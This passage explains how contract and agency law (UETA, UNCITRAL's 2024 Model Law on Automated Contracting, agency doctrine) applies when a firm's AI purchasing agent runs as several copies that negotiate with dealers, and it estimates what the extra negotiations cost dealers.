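The firm probably can't escape a second purchase by arguing that no human approved it. Most US states have adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute with a section on automated transactions. In Maine's version, the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The next subsection, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Maine Statutes*, also allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a person. Neither rule makes an exception for a buyer that runs several copies of its agent, so two acceptances would ordinarily create two contracts.

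The international rules are more detailed. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 as a template for national laws and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The guide starts from the principle that a business using such a system bears the risk of its output.

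Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception only when the system's user could not reasonably have expected an action and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The other party then cannot rely on that action.

| What the copies do | Could the firm have expected it? | Would the dealer know it was unexpected? | Can the dealer rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
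| Accept offers from two different dealers | Yes, if both had authority to accept | No | Probably |
| Agree to pay $415,000 instead of $41,500 | Probably not | Almost certainly | Probably not |
| Order the same machine twice from one dealer | Arguably | Probably | Unclear |

*An application of article 8's two conditions, not a court's ruling.*

The first row is the double acceptance from the earlier example. A firm that gives several copies authority to buy can hardly argue that two purchases were unforeseeable, and neither dealer has reason to suspect a mistake.

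Copies may also contradict each other. For example, one copy might tell dealer A that the firm will collect the machine, and a replacement copy, started after a software crash, might say that the firm expects delivery. Under article 7 both statements are the firm's, and ordinary contract law determines which one counts. It is even less clear what the firm knows. If a dealer mentions a defect to one copy and another copy then buys the machine, a court may have to decide whether the firm knew about the defect when it bought the machine. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on the state of mind behind automated actions but left the question to judges.

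A firm can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a procedure with each dealer first, which article 7 allows. Each dealer could accept that only a message from the gate, with an order number, commits the firm. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for such agreements, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of the May 2026 draft.

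Telling dealers about the gate would also help under agency law, which governs people who act for others. A principal is bound when its agent has *actual authority*, meaning permission, or *apparent authority*, meaning the principal has led others to believe the agent has permission. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that if the law didn't protect the other side, principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest. A firm would be doing this if it let six copies accept offers and then called five of the acceptances mistakes.

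Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law to software directly, because a program cannot consent to represent anyone and does not fear being sued. A human agent who hides the principal's identity becomes personally liable for the contract, which gives the agent a reason to disclose it. A copy has no such reason, but its developer can program it to name the firm and state the limits of its authority in every first message. Desai and Riedl think such technical controls could be stronger than those the law places on human agents.

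### Which copy is the agent?

If something goes wrong, a dealer or a court may also ask which copy was responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, one of which may have broken the law. They ask whether the copies are one agent or seventeen, and separate this into two problems. *Thin identity* links each action to a responsible human. *Thick identity* groups AI systems into lasting agents with consistent goals, so that the law can give those agents incentives.

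For the packaging firm's contracts, thin identity is usually enough, because all six copies work for the firm and the dealer only needs to know that the message came from one of them. Thick identity would matter if the law punished AI systems directly. Punishing one copy would have little effect if the other five shared its goal and could keep pursuing it.

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity, the *algorithmic corporation*, that AI systems would run and people would own. Every action taken under its digital certificate would legally count as its own, so it couldn't avoid a second purchase by blaming a copy that had exceeded its instructions. Its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, so a firm could limit the damage from a double purchase by giving the entity only enough money for one machine. Dealers would probably then ask for payment in advance. No existing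 law provides for such an entity, and the proposal's value for contracts would depend on what dealers thought of it.

### What many copies cost the dealers

Simultaneous negotiation costs the buyer little partly because dealers bear some of the expense. With six threads and a $40,000 cap, the packaging firm buys a machine 82% of the time, so dealers take part in an average of 7.3 negotiations per sale. With one dealer and a $42,000 cap, the average is two. If each negotiation cost a dealer $50 and every buyer switched from the one-dealer plan to the six-thread plan, dealers' cost per sale would rise from $100 to $365, and they would presumably try to raise prices to recover the difference.

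Dealers' acceptances would also be worth less to them. The six-thread plan produces 1.5 acceptances on average, of which the firm uses 0.82, so 45% lead to no sale. Dealers can make negotiating cheaper by having their own delegates answer routine messages, but a machine set aside for one customer is still unavailable to others.

Dealers could also misjudge demand. Ten enquiries in a morning may come from ten customers or from ten copies of one customer's delegate. A dealer who assumes there are ten customers has a reason to hold out for a higher price, so a firm that sends several copies to the same dealer without saying so could push up the price it pays.

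Dealers can defend themselves by asking for a deposit before they hold a machine or by making offers that expire within the hour. They can also refuse to deal with delegates that don't identify their principal. As Desai and Riedl note, software can't complete a purchase without the seller's cooperation. Fewer dealers may reply to a firm known for collecting acceptances and abandoning nearly half of them.
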